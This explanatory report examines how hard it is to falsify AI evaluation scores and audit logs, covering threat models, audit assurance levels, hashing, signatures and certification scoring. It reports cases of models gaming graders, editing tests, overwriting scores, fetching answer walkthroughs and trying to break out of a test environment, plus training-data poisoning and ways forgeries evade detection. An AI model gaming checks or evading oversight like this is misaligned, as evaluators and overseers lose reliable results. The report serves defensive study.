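# Assessing how hard it is to tamper with AI evaluation results and audit logs

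## What counts as tampering with an AI evaluation or an audit log

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. An audit log is a stored record of events, used to check afterwards what happened. People rely on both when they cannot watch a system themselves, such as when a company decides whether to release a model, a hospital chooses between two products, or an investigator examines what an automated assistant did with a customer's account. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) already shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Anyone who wants to change such a decision therefore has a reason to want the score or the log altered. Assessing how hard tampering is requires first defining what counts as tampering.

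### From the model to the published score

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser. To test one, the evaluator first chooses a model version. The test consists of items, each with instructions and some way to recognise a right answer. Software called the harness runs the items, passes them to the model and collects its output. The model usually also works within a scaffold of prompts, tools and feedback loops. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, its answer goes to a grader. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the grader may compare the answer with a stored string, run small test programs on it, or pass it to a second language model that acts as judge. The harness stores each item's score and the overall average, and someone copies the average into a report.

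Each of these links can be altered. An evaluator could test one model version and print the name of another. Test items can leak. The *leaderboard integrity update* from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, describes an agent called OB-1, made by the company OpenBlock, that carried encrypted solutions inside its own program file. An earlier OB-1 submission altered the harness by running with changed time limits. METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, has seen models tamper with the grader, raising their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Background* to evaluation cheating (2025) collects this and similar cases.

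The stored score can be false even when everything before it was sound. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness between rounds to perform better. Its opening example is a large, mostly harmless code change in which two lines overwrite the overall accuracy with 1.0, a perfect score, just before the program saves it to disk. In such a system, a false score also affects later rounds, because the program uses recorded scores to select the best variant and builds the next round on it. The last place a result can be falsified is the published report. A wrong figure there contradicts the stored score but changes nothing earlier in the process, so only a reader who has both can notice.

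### The life of a log entry

A log entry has a shorter chain of four steps: an event happens, software records it, a file or database stores it, and someone checks it later. Evaluators use Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which illustrates all four steps.

Logging can miss events, such as a command that an agent runs. UK AISI's change log for Inspect lists a fix that stops agent commands from bypassing the transcript, and another for events that went missing from one task while a different task was suppressing its own. Other gaps are deliberate. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for any calls that fail, because storing all of them would take too much space.

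By default, the log is an ordinary file in a folder on the evaluator's machine. Inspect has a function for correcting scores that preserves the original value and records who made the change and why, but it also lets a user load a log, change it and write it back. The edit history therefore helps honest editors document their changes, but anyone who can write to the file can bypass it. For re-scoring, UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a default mode that adds new scores beside the old ones and a second mode that removes the old ones.

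Checking is the last link, and it can fail even when the file is intact. One bug that UK AISI fixed made a reading function skip some test samples, so a reviewer would have seen an incomplete log even though nobody had altered it. A dishonest party could get the same effect by giving the reviewer a different copy. The best defence at this stage is to compare the file with an outside record. Inspect stores the identification numbers that model providers attach to requests and responses, so a reviewer can ask the provider about a particular call. If the provider still has its records and is willing to check them, it would find no match for an invented entry.

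### Tampering, honest error and badly designed tests

Tampering means deliberately making a result or record differ from what an honest procedure would have produced, by changing the procedure, its data or its output. NIST's glossary defines tampering similarly, but covers only intentional acts that are "unauthorized". That condition is too narrow for AI evaluations, because a company that tests its own model owns the harness, the grader and the log, and its staff have permission to edit all of them. Under the definition used here, a company that falsifies its own files is tampering, but an engineer who repairs a faulty grader and says so is not.

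Honest errors can be just as large, so a wrong score is weak evidence of intent to mislead. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, that caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict grading in another benchmark, CORE-Bench, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

Nor is a bad test tampering. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the agents' ranking hardly moved. The old scores were misleading, but they were what the procedure produced when people followed it. (A developer can also mislead by publishing only its best results, again without altering a record.)

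The word "deliberately" makes the definition hard to apply. An auditor can compare two versions of a file but cannot tell from them why the change was made, and it is unclear what a motive would be for an AI agent. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving intent out. They classify an edit by where in the harness it acts and which obligation it breaks, such as the requirement that a record match the value it represents. Both the location and the broken obligation must be decidable from the code before and after the change. This is probably the only workable test for automated edits. Intent still seems worth considering when a person made the edit, because it separates fraud from error, even though it will sometimes be impossible to prove.

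"Tampering" has a second meaning, which regularly causes confusion. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) uses "model tampering" to mean changing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activations. Evaluators do this to find out what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. In a talk on the same work, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) reports that for 64 of 65 models, a little extra training drew out more harmful capability than the best of five prompt-based attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) also uses "tampering" in this sense. This kind of tampering leaves the evaluation honest as long as the evaluator openly reports the score as the modified model's and doesn't pass it off as the original's.

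### Where cheating and tampering part

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses a different concept, evaluation cheating. Hamin and Edelman (2025) define this as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, to solve the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They distinguish solution contamination, where the model obtains information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automated scoring without doing the intended task. NIST explains that the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating, not the model's, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of its logs, depending on the benchmark and the method.

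A case from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a secret string, suggests that a model can cheat on an evaluation without tampering with it. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had fetched a published walkthrough from the internet, searched it for text in the right format and submitted the string it found. CAISI counts this as cheating, although its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI's instructions had not forbidden models to look up answers. The resulting score is a poor measure of hacking skill, but it is hard to call this tampering, because the harness allowed internet access, the grader correctly found that the string matched, and the log recorded what happened.

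People changed OB-1's time limits and no model exploited anything, so CAISI's definition does not cover this case. Whether it was tampering depends on what OpenBlock knew. The company said it had not known that changing the limits was against the rules, and it resubmitted soon afterwards. If that is true, the change was an honest mistake about the rules. The encrypted solutions are much harder to explain as a mistake, since someone is unlikely to encrypt an answer key by accident, and OpenBlock later apologised publicly.

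Whether an edit counts as tampering can depend on which file is changed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, CAISI saw the model o4-mini disable a check inside the program it was supposed to repair. The model was allowed to change that program, so this was cheating but not tampering. Other runs contained edits to the test files that the grader relies on, which are attempts to tamper with the evaluation procedure. These attempts always failed because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

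Other organisations define cheating differently. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) uses the term for actions that fall outside a task's scope or break its explicit rules, without implying an intent to deceive. Terminal-Bench uses "cheating" only for people who submit agents and calls a model's use of loopholes "reward hacking". Comparing cheating figures from different organisations therefore requires knowing how each one defines the term.

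### Resistance and evidence

Tamper resistance is how much effort an alteration takes. Safes have ratings for it, such as TL-15. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers with the manufacturer's drawings attack the safe's door for 15 minutes, counting only the time their tools are at work. The safe passes if they neither open it nor make a hole of six square inches.

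Tamper evidence is how likely someone is to notice an alteration afterwards. For example, a thief can cut the metal strap on a railway wagon's door in moments, but the strap carries a serial number and cannot be rejoined. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, insists that it is wrong to call such seals "tamper-resistant", since many break easily and are valuable because they are difficult to repair. Some devices, which he calls barrier seals, combine a lock with a seal, but tamper resistance and tamper evidence don't always occur together. A thief who knows the combination can empty a safe and leave it looking untouched.

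The same is true of records. A database that only two administrators can change is resistant to tampering by everyone else, but if the administrators' changes leave no trace, it provides no evidence of their tampering. A results file emailed to forty people has no resistance, since each can edit their own copy, but any edited copy will differ from the other thirty-nine.

A competent person also has to examine the evidence. At a conference on security seals, Johnston and his colleagues asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify which food and drug packages an undergraduate had quickly opened with readily available tools. The experts did no better than random guessing. The test was brief and used consumer packaging, which Johnston considers poorly designed, but it shows why we can infer little about the chance of detection from the presence of a seal.

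### Fingerprints and signatures for files

A hash function can provide a kind of seal for digital records. It turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length that depends on the file's entire contents. NIST's glossary entry *hash function* compares this value to a fingerprint. For an approved function, nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same fingerprint, or construct a file to fit a fingerprint chosen in advance. An auditor who recorded a log's fingerprint in March can compute it again in December, and if even one digit of the log has changed, the two fingerprints will not match. The auditor must store the March fingerprint somewhere safe, because if it is kept next to the log, whoever edits the log can replace it too. A hash chain extends the method to logs that keep growing.

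A digital signature links a file to a person or organisation. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a value from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, a signature proves where the data came from and that it has not changed since, and makes it harder for the signer to deny the signature later. It does not prove that the data is true, because an evaluator can falsify a score and then sign it with a valid signature. A thief with a stolen key can also produce a valid signature.

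Signatures also become less secure over time. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST said in December 2026 that it would speed up the retirement of older methods that a powerful quantum computer could break, but it gave no new dates. A log that must stay checkable for ten years may need to be re-signed with newer methods before the old signatures become unreliable.

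### Hard for whom, and to do what

A safe's TL-15 rating is meaningful because it specifies who the attackers are, what they know and what size of hole counts as a break-in. Claims about how hard it is to tamper with an evaluation need the same kind of detail. An employee with write access to the results folder can alter a stored score in minutes, while an outsider has to break into the system first. A model under test starts inside a closed environment, and what it can reach depends on how well the evaluator has isolated that environment. In one test that UK AISI had misconfigured so that it had no solution, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alert and failed, but UK AISI says it could have worked against weaker infrastructure.

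The effort needed to tamper depends as much on the goal as on the attacker. On a test of 500 items, reversing the grade on one answer moves the score by 0.2 percentage points, which few readers would notice and would rarely change a decision. Raising the published score from 60% to 70% takes a single edit to the average, but anyone who recomputes it from the individual items will find the discrepancy. To pass that check, the forger has to change 50 failures to passes and, if the reviewer reads transcripts, also write 50 believable solutions. Replacing the whole log means inventing every call to the model, including request numbers that the provider could check against its records and find missing. Deleting the log is much easier and may be enough to hide a single event, as long as nobody expects to see a log.

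## Who might tamper, and what they can reach

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. For AI evaluations and audit logs, it should cover at least five attackers: the company whose model is being tested, an employee acting alone, an outsider, the evaluator or auditor, and the tested model itself. The kind of false result they want depends on the attacker and the test. A company that sells a coding assistant gains from a higher score on a coding test, but it gains from a lower score on a test of whether its model can help someone build a weapon, because a high score there might oblige it to delay the release.

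### Five attackers

The company that makes the model has the most to gain and the most access. A good result can bring a release forward or win a contract. When a company tests its own model, it controls every step from the choice of model version to the published report, so it can alter any of them without breaking into anything. Outside testing removes only some of this control. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who propose a system of audits for the companies that build the most advanced models, point out that such a company keeps many models, including internal research versions and variants for single customers. An auditor can examine the best-behaved one and miss a riskier one. The model provider's records can expose an invented log entry, but they are much weaker evidence here because the provider is the company under suspicion.

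An employee acting alone may want to hit a bonus target, hide a mistake or hurt the employer, or may have been bribed or blackmailed. What they can reach depends on their job. The engineer who runs the harness can change stored scores but may need a colleague's approval to change the grader, while a press officer can change only the figure in the report. Unlike the company, a lone employee also has to deceive colleagues, any of whom may have another copy of the file. The US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how to stop the theft of AI models, and they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

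Outsiders include rival companies, criminals and foreign governments. Most have to gain access first, which need not take much skill. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research secrets, asked experts how attackers of different strengths could gain access. The experts thought that even the weakest could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's ability.

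An outsider can try to tamper with a model's training data by publicly posting text that a company may later collect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. The planted text let users get around the model's safeguards. It didn't change any scores or logs, but a safety test that missed the weakness would give the model too high a score.

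Outside evaluators may have reason to tamper, either to please a client whose fees they depend on or to hide sloppy work. They control their own harness, grader, logs and report, but see only as much of the company's models and records as the company allows. Companies have reason to be cautious, as Tlaie and Farrell (2025) warn in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that remote evaluations are open to model theft, manipulation and data leaks. If the evaluator works on the company's machines instead, the company may be able to read the test questions or interfere with the run. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests.

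The tested model's goals are hard to determine, but it may not need a motive to tamper, because training that rewards it for passing tests can also reward it for cheating. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among their four main threat actors. The model starts inside the test with access to its task files and tools, and usually has only until the run ends, but it gets many tries. If it has a 1% chance of reaching the grader in any one run, it has about a 99% chance of reaching it at least once in 500 independent runs. If the company also uses the model as a coding assistant for work on the harness, the model can reach more, because it then has roughly the access of an employee.

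### The same control against different attackers

Suppose a company keeps its evaluation results on a server that only three administrators can access, each with a password and a physical security key. Every login sends an alert to the security team. An outsider would have to steal a password and a key, and the alert would have to go unread. Most employees face nearly the same obstacles. For an administrator, the only obstacle is the alert. The company faces none, because it appoints the administrators, issues the keys and employs the people who read the alerts. These controls protect the results well against outsiders, but they are no evidence that the company hasn't altered the results itself.

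Anchoring, in which a log's owner sends the log's current fingerprint to an outside party, has almost the opposite pattern. If the company sends a fingerprint to a regulator every night, it cannot rewrite last month's entries without causing a mismatch. Anchoring doesn't keep outsiders off the server, though it may later help show that someone changed the log. The company can also still write a false entry in the afternoon and send the regulator a correct fingerprint of the false log that night.

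Isolating the test environment helps keep the model from tampering but does little to stop anyone else. Having an outside auditor rerun the tests restrains the company, but it requires trust in the auditor. Adding up a company's controls is therefore a poor way to measure its tamper resistance, since five strong controls might all work against the same attacker.

### Sandia's generic threat matrix

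Security analysts have long graded attackers by what they can do, so that a defender can say which grade a system should withstand. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed one such scheme so that intelligence agencies could tell power companies and similar firms what an attacker could do without revealing classified details. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) sorts attackers into eight levels, with Level 1 the most dangerous.

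Each level combines attributes from two families, commitment and resources. Commitment covers intensity (how much the attacker will risk), stealth (how well they can keep their plans secret) and the time they can spend. Resources cover the number of technical staff, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical attack, and access (the ability to place someone inside a restricted system). The levels range from Level 1, an attacker with hundreds of technical staff, years or decades to prepare and high ratings on everything else, to Level 8, one person or a few people with days or weeks to prepare and low ratings on everything else.

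*Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), a later Sandia report, explains why the levels have numbers instead of names. Labels such as "hacktivist" or "malicious insider" bring preconceptions about motives and resources, which make it harder to assess what the attacker can actually do. Sandia treats money as a multiplier rather than an attribute, because currency values change and a sum of money is hard to translate into ability. Spending can even weaken an attacker in one respect, since buying outside help makes detection more likely.

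The eight levels fit the tampering problem badly. A lone employee has high access, but the only level with high access is Level 1, where the attacker also has hundreds of staff and decades to work. When an attacker fits no level exactly, Duggan and colleagues tell the analyst to choose the most similar one. For a moderately skilled employee with a few weeks to spare, that is probably Level 6, which covers one person or a few with medium knowledge and weeks to months to work. But Level 6 has low access, defined as being unable to get anyone inside. An analyst who follows the rule therefore ignores the inside access that makes the employee dangerous.

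A dishonest company fits the matrix no better. It may have hundreds of experts and complete access, yet be unwilling to risk prison and have no skill at physical attack. Duggan and colleagues expect attackers with larger technical staffs to have greater intensity, and they rule out high computer knowledge with low physical knowledge. They had other attackers in mind, and one of their case studies is the 2007 wave of attacks on Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites. Mateski and colleagues compare the matrix with Cyber Prep, a scheme from the research organisation MITRE. Cyber Prep grades capability, intent and targeting separately, so an attacker can have high capability and low intent. That suits a company better, although Cyber Prep has no separate grade for access.

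The individual attributes are more useful than the levels. An analyst can describe the employee as one person with medium skill, a few weeks and high access, without assigning a numbered level. The access attribute easily covers insiders, since Sandia National Laboratories' training slides, *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008), define high access as access through employment or a "turned insider". The slides also treat stealth as something an attacker needs, while the 2007 report treats it as an ability. The slides rate stealth high when discovery would make the attack fail. By that definition, nearly everyone who falsifies a record needs high stealth, because a false score is useful only while people believe it.

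### RAND's five capacity levels

RAND's scale ranks attackers by "operational capacity" (OC), which combines people, time, money and starting position. Attackers at each level can do everything that attackers at lower levels can. On Sandia's scale, by contrast, a Level 7 attacker has more people and time than a Level 6 attacker, but less knowledge. RAND published its scale in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused it unchanged in July 2026. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

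| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
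| OC3 | Insider | Far fewer resources than a syndicate | Not specified | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, help from a state |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

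Insiders share OC3 with crime syndicates, although the two have little in common as attackers. RAND groups them because it judges that protecting a company robustly against either takes a similar investment. RAND wrote the scale for the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* covers only stealing, copying or mimicking them, and leaves the protection of a model's integrity to others. It also addresses its advice to AI companies, so it always treats the company as the defender.

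Falsifying a record presents different obstacles from stealing model weights. RAND expects the size of the weights, which run to terabytes, to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A score is only a few characters long, and changing it doesn't move any data out of the company. A thief needs permission to read a file, whereas a forger needs permission to write to it, and a company may have restricted one much more carefully than the other. RAND lists poorly protected copies as a weakness because a thief needs only one of them, but extra copies make forgery harder because the forger has to change every copy that a reviewer might compare.

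A forger also has to stay undetected after the tampering, unlike a thief, who has succeeded once the copy is made, even if the company discovers the loss the next morning. The forgery has to go unnoticed at least until someone acts on the false result, and perhaps for as long as anyone keeps the log.

These differences can change the order of the ladder. A junior engineer with write access is better placed to change one stored score than an OC4 intelligence agency that still has to find a way in, though the agency may have the advantage in making a false log agree with copies at three other organisations. RAND's budgets also need careful interpretation, because RAND warns that the price of an attack is a poor guide to what a state can do. A state reuses tools it has already paid for, so each further attack costs it much less. This applies even more strongly to a company that tampers with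 its own evaluation, since it needed the harness, servers and staff anyway.

### What auditors assume about deception

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company's safety and security. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They describe their price estimates as highly uncertain.

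| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated price | Expected readiness | Assumption about deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible, with early pilots done | Company statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key systems, samples of logs, internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
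| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed logs, accounts of computing use | Several million dollars a year | At least very difficult today | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, computing hardware and governance | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible today | The company may be a well-resourced, determined cheat |

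At AAL-1 the auditor runs private tests on the system and can turn some of its safety filters on and off. The auditor learns about the rest of the company mostly from written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff. Brundage and colleagues say that audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud.

AAL-2 replaces much of this trust with direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one customers receive. These checks can expose carelessness or a company that has shown only its most favourable results. They cannot reliably expose long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud, because the auditor assumes that the rest resembles the sample.

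From AAL-3 upwards, auditors are expected to look for deception by the company. Several auditors stay for years, may examine anything that worries them, and answer to an oversight body that can inspect the audit. They should catch most concealment, but a company could still deceive them by compromising the monitoring equipment or by colluding with others. AAL-4 is meant to withstand even those methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety, and expect it to rely on tools such as hardware attestation, a device's signed statement of what software it is running. Even an AAL-4 audit could miss a completely new method of evasion or hardware that someone compromised before delivery.

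The four levels can partly be read as grades of attacker, from an honest but careless company at the bottom to a hostile state at the top. Each level's assumptions show what an audit leaves open to a would-be cheat. At AAL-2, deceiving the auditor outside the sample may be enough, while AAL-3 requires compromised monitoring or a conspiracy. An analyst could treat each of these as the start of an attack path and estimate how hard it would be to carry out.

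But the levels contain no such estimate. The prices are for the audit, and a $1 million audit does not imply that deceiving the auditor would cost even $1,000. Suppose a company has run 200 internal evaluations and falsified one, and the auditor picks 20 at random to repeat. The auditor has a 10% chance of picking the false one, whether falsifying it took a minute or a month. Two companies could pass AAL-2 audits with the same conclusion even if one keeps its results in an ordinary folder and the other lodges fingerprints of its results with three outside parties.

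The levels also deal mainly with one of the five attackers, since most of their rules about deception concern the company. Rules on independence, such as cooling-off periods and a ban at AAL-3 on depending on a single client for revenue, address the auditor's motives. No level is devoted to an employee who deceives both the company and the auditor, or to an outsider who has secretly changed the company's records. A company could pass on a false log in good faith, and the AAL-2 assumption that it is not deceiving anyone would still be true.

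### Whether any standard names the attacker

Auditors have little guidance on which attackers an evaluation score or audit log should withstand, and none of the documents discussed here sets a standard for it. RAND's scale defines its attackers precisely, but for theft rather than tampering. Banerjee and Aarne say that nothing equivalent exists for integrity, which they define as keeping AI systems free of secret or unauthorised changes. Their own threat model covers tampering with models, not with scores or logs, and its four actors are nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. It does not list the company that develops the model. Tlaie and Farrell recommend classifying threats to outside evaluations by the attacker's capacity and intent, which would at least make evaluators say whom they are guarding against. Brundage and colleagues come closest to naming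 the company as a possible cheat, but their proposal is not binding.

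## The attack potential scale used in security certification

Security certification has a scale for how much effort a particular attack takes, which a buyer cannot learn from ranking attackers by skill, money or access. Under Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for certifying the security of IT products, a laboratory tries to break a product such as a smartcard or a firewall, and scores attacks by the effort they need. The total score is called the attack potential. The product fails if an attack works and its total is too low. An annex to *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria methodology that laboratories follow, gives the calculation.

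### The five factors

The laboratory scores a complete attack path, from finding the weakness to using it, and adds up the points for five factors.

| Factor | What the laboratory estimates | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
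| Expertise | General skill with this type of product and attack | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Access to the product, or number of copies needed | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
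| Equipment | Hardware and software needed | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms, hardware and attack techniques. "Multiple experts" applies only when different steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. Adding people with the same skill does not raise the score, so ten proficient attackers still score 3.

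The rating for knowledge of the target depends on how closely the developer guards the information. Restricted information goes to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive information stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have critical information.

The window of opportunity is easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product. It is moderate if the attack needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult if the attack exceeds either limit. An attacker may need many copies because some attacks destroy the device. A window of "none" has no point value because the attack is impossible. For example, if a key changes every week and stealing it takes two weeks, the key will always have expired before the thief can use it. This is less certain for audit logs, because a thief can use an expired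 key to forge old entries if reviewers accept its signature on them.

Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can easily download or buy. Specialised equipment, such as tools for measuring a chip's power consumption, takes some effort to get. Bespoke equipment has to be specially made, is very expensive, or has controlled distribution.

Common Criteria treats motivation as part of attack potential, but motivation gets no points in this table. The stated reason is that, except in extreme cases, it is difficult to estimate the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation. The value of the target is also subjective. Motivation matters earlier, when the developer considers who might attack the product and chooses which level of resistance to aim for.

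### From points to a pass or a fail

The highest possible total is 57, but everything from 25 upwards falls into one band.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
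| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |

AVA_VAN is the standard's code for vulnerability analysis. A product at AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 must resist attackers with Basic attack potential. At AVA_VAN.3, the product must resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, at AVA_VAN.4 Moderate, and at AVA_VAN.5 High.

A product evaluated at AVA_VAN.5 has to resist attackers with High potential, so a successful attack rated High is enough to fail it. The band names are easy to misread as meaning that a well-protected product may be excused for failing to stop such an attack. Common Criteria gives the example of a 21-point attack that breaks a product whose developer chose AVA_VAN.5, which fails the product however many other attacks it has withstood.

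AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 require the same resistance to attack, but AVA_VAN.2 requires the laboratory to search more for vulnerabilities. *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (Common Criteria Maintenance Board, 2025) calls AVA_VAN.1 a "vulnerability survey"; at AVA_VAN.2, the laboratory also does its own unstructured analysis. The document also lists the AVA_VAN level included in each Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), a broader grade from 1 to 7 that also covers design documents, testing and the developer's working practices. EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and only EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5.

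The European Union's certification scheme has two grades, "substantial" and "high". ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025) defines "substantial" by attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" by attackers with significant ones. But "high" covers everything from AVA_VAN.3 upwards, according to Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, a paper from Italy's national cybersecurity agency. A buyer who sees only "high" therefore can't tell whether the certificate tolerates attacks that score 14 points or more, or only those that score at least 25.

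### Weaknesses that a certificate tolerates

A residual vulnerability is a known weakness that a certified product may have because exploiting it takes more effort than the product is certified to resist. Malacario and colleagues compare this to accepting a residual risk. At AVA_VAN.3, for example, a product may have a weakness that an expert could exploit after a month's work with specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access to the device. That attack scores 14 points, just inside the Moderate band. The effort required would probably stop a casual thief, but a company that owns the device and employs such an expert could easily carry out the attack.

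Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), a laboratory isn't expected to test attacks that need more than the assumed attack potential, and classes them as residual. The 2020 version requires laboratories to report only the residual vulnerabilities in the next band up, on the grounds that they typically don't recognise more demanding ones. In an AVA_VAN.2 certification, that means reporting Enhanced-Basic attacks but not Moderate ones. An empty list of residual vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence that a determined attacker would find nothing.

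### An example: the signing key of an audit log

Suppose a device holds the private key that signs a company's audit log, and a forger wants to extract the key. A laboratory finds an attack that takes an expert one month and requires specialised equipment, a couple of weeks with the device, and information that the manufacturer keeps within particular teams.

| Factor | Value | Points | Total if this factor alone falls one step |
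|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month | 4 | 23 (up to 2 weeks) |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | 22 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the target | Sensitive | 7 | 21 (restricted) |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate | 4 | 22 (easy) |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | 21 (standard) |
| **Total** | **Beyond High** | **25** | **High in every case** |

The device can be certified even at AVA_VAN.5, with the attack as a residual vulnerability. But 25 is the lowest total in its band, so if any factor drops one step, the attack falls to High and the device fails AVA_VAN.5. A larger drop in one factor can lower the attack by two bands. For example, if someone publishes the manufacturer's design documents, the knowledge score drops from 7 to 0 and the total from 25 to 18, which is Moderate, and the device also fails AVA_VAN.4.

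The total also depends on who is attacking. An outsider who needs a month of unnoticed access has a difficult window of opportunity, which adds 10 points and brings the total to 31. The company that owns the device has unlimited access, which adds 0 points and leaves the total at 21. The device therefore resists High attackers from outside but not the company.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

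The general scale gives one total for the whole attack, but European certifiers score attacks on smartcards in two parts. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, separates "identification", which is developing an attack and showing that it succeeds, from "exploitation", which is repeating it on another copy of the product. ENISA explains that people who rely on certificates need to know how hard each part is, because somebody may publish the finished attack online.

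ENISA assumes that a different person repeats the attack, using a step-by-step script written by the first attacker. The script includes details such as where and when to disturb the chip, so the second attacker needs less time and often less skill. ENISA admits that this is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not want to share a profitable method.

| Factor | Values | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
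|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 1 hour; 1 day; 1 week; 1 month; over 1 month | 0; 1; 2; 3; 5 | 0; 3; 4; 6; 8 |
| Expertise | Layman; proficient; expert; multiple experts | 0; 2; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Knowledge | Public; restricted; sensitive; critical | 0; 2; 4; 6 | 0; 2; 3; 5 |
| Copies needed | Under 10; under 30; under 100; over 100 | 0; 1; 2; 3 | 0; 2; 4; 6 |
| Equipment | None; standard; specialised; bespoke; multiple bespoke | 0; 1; 3; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6; 8 |

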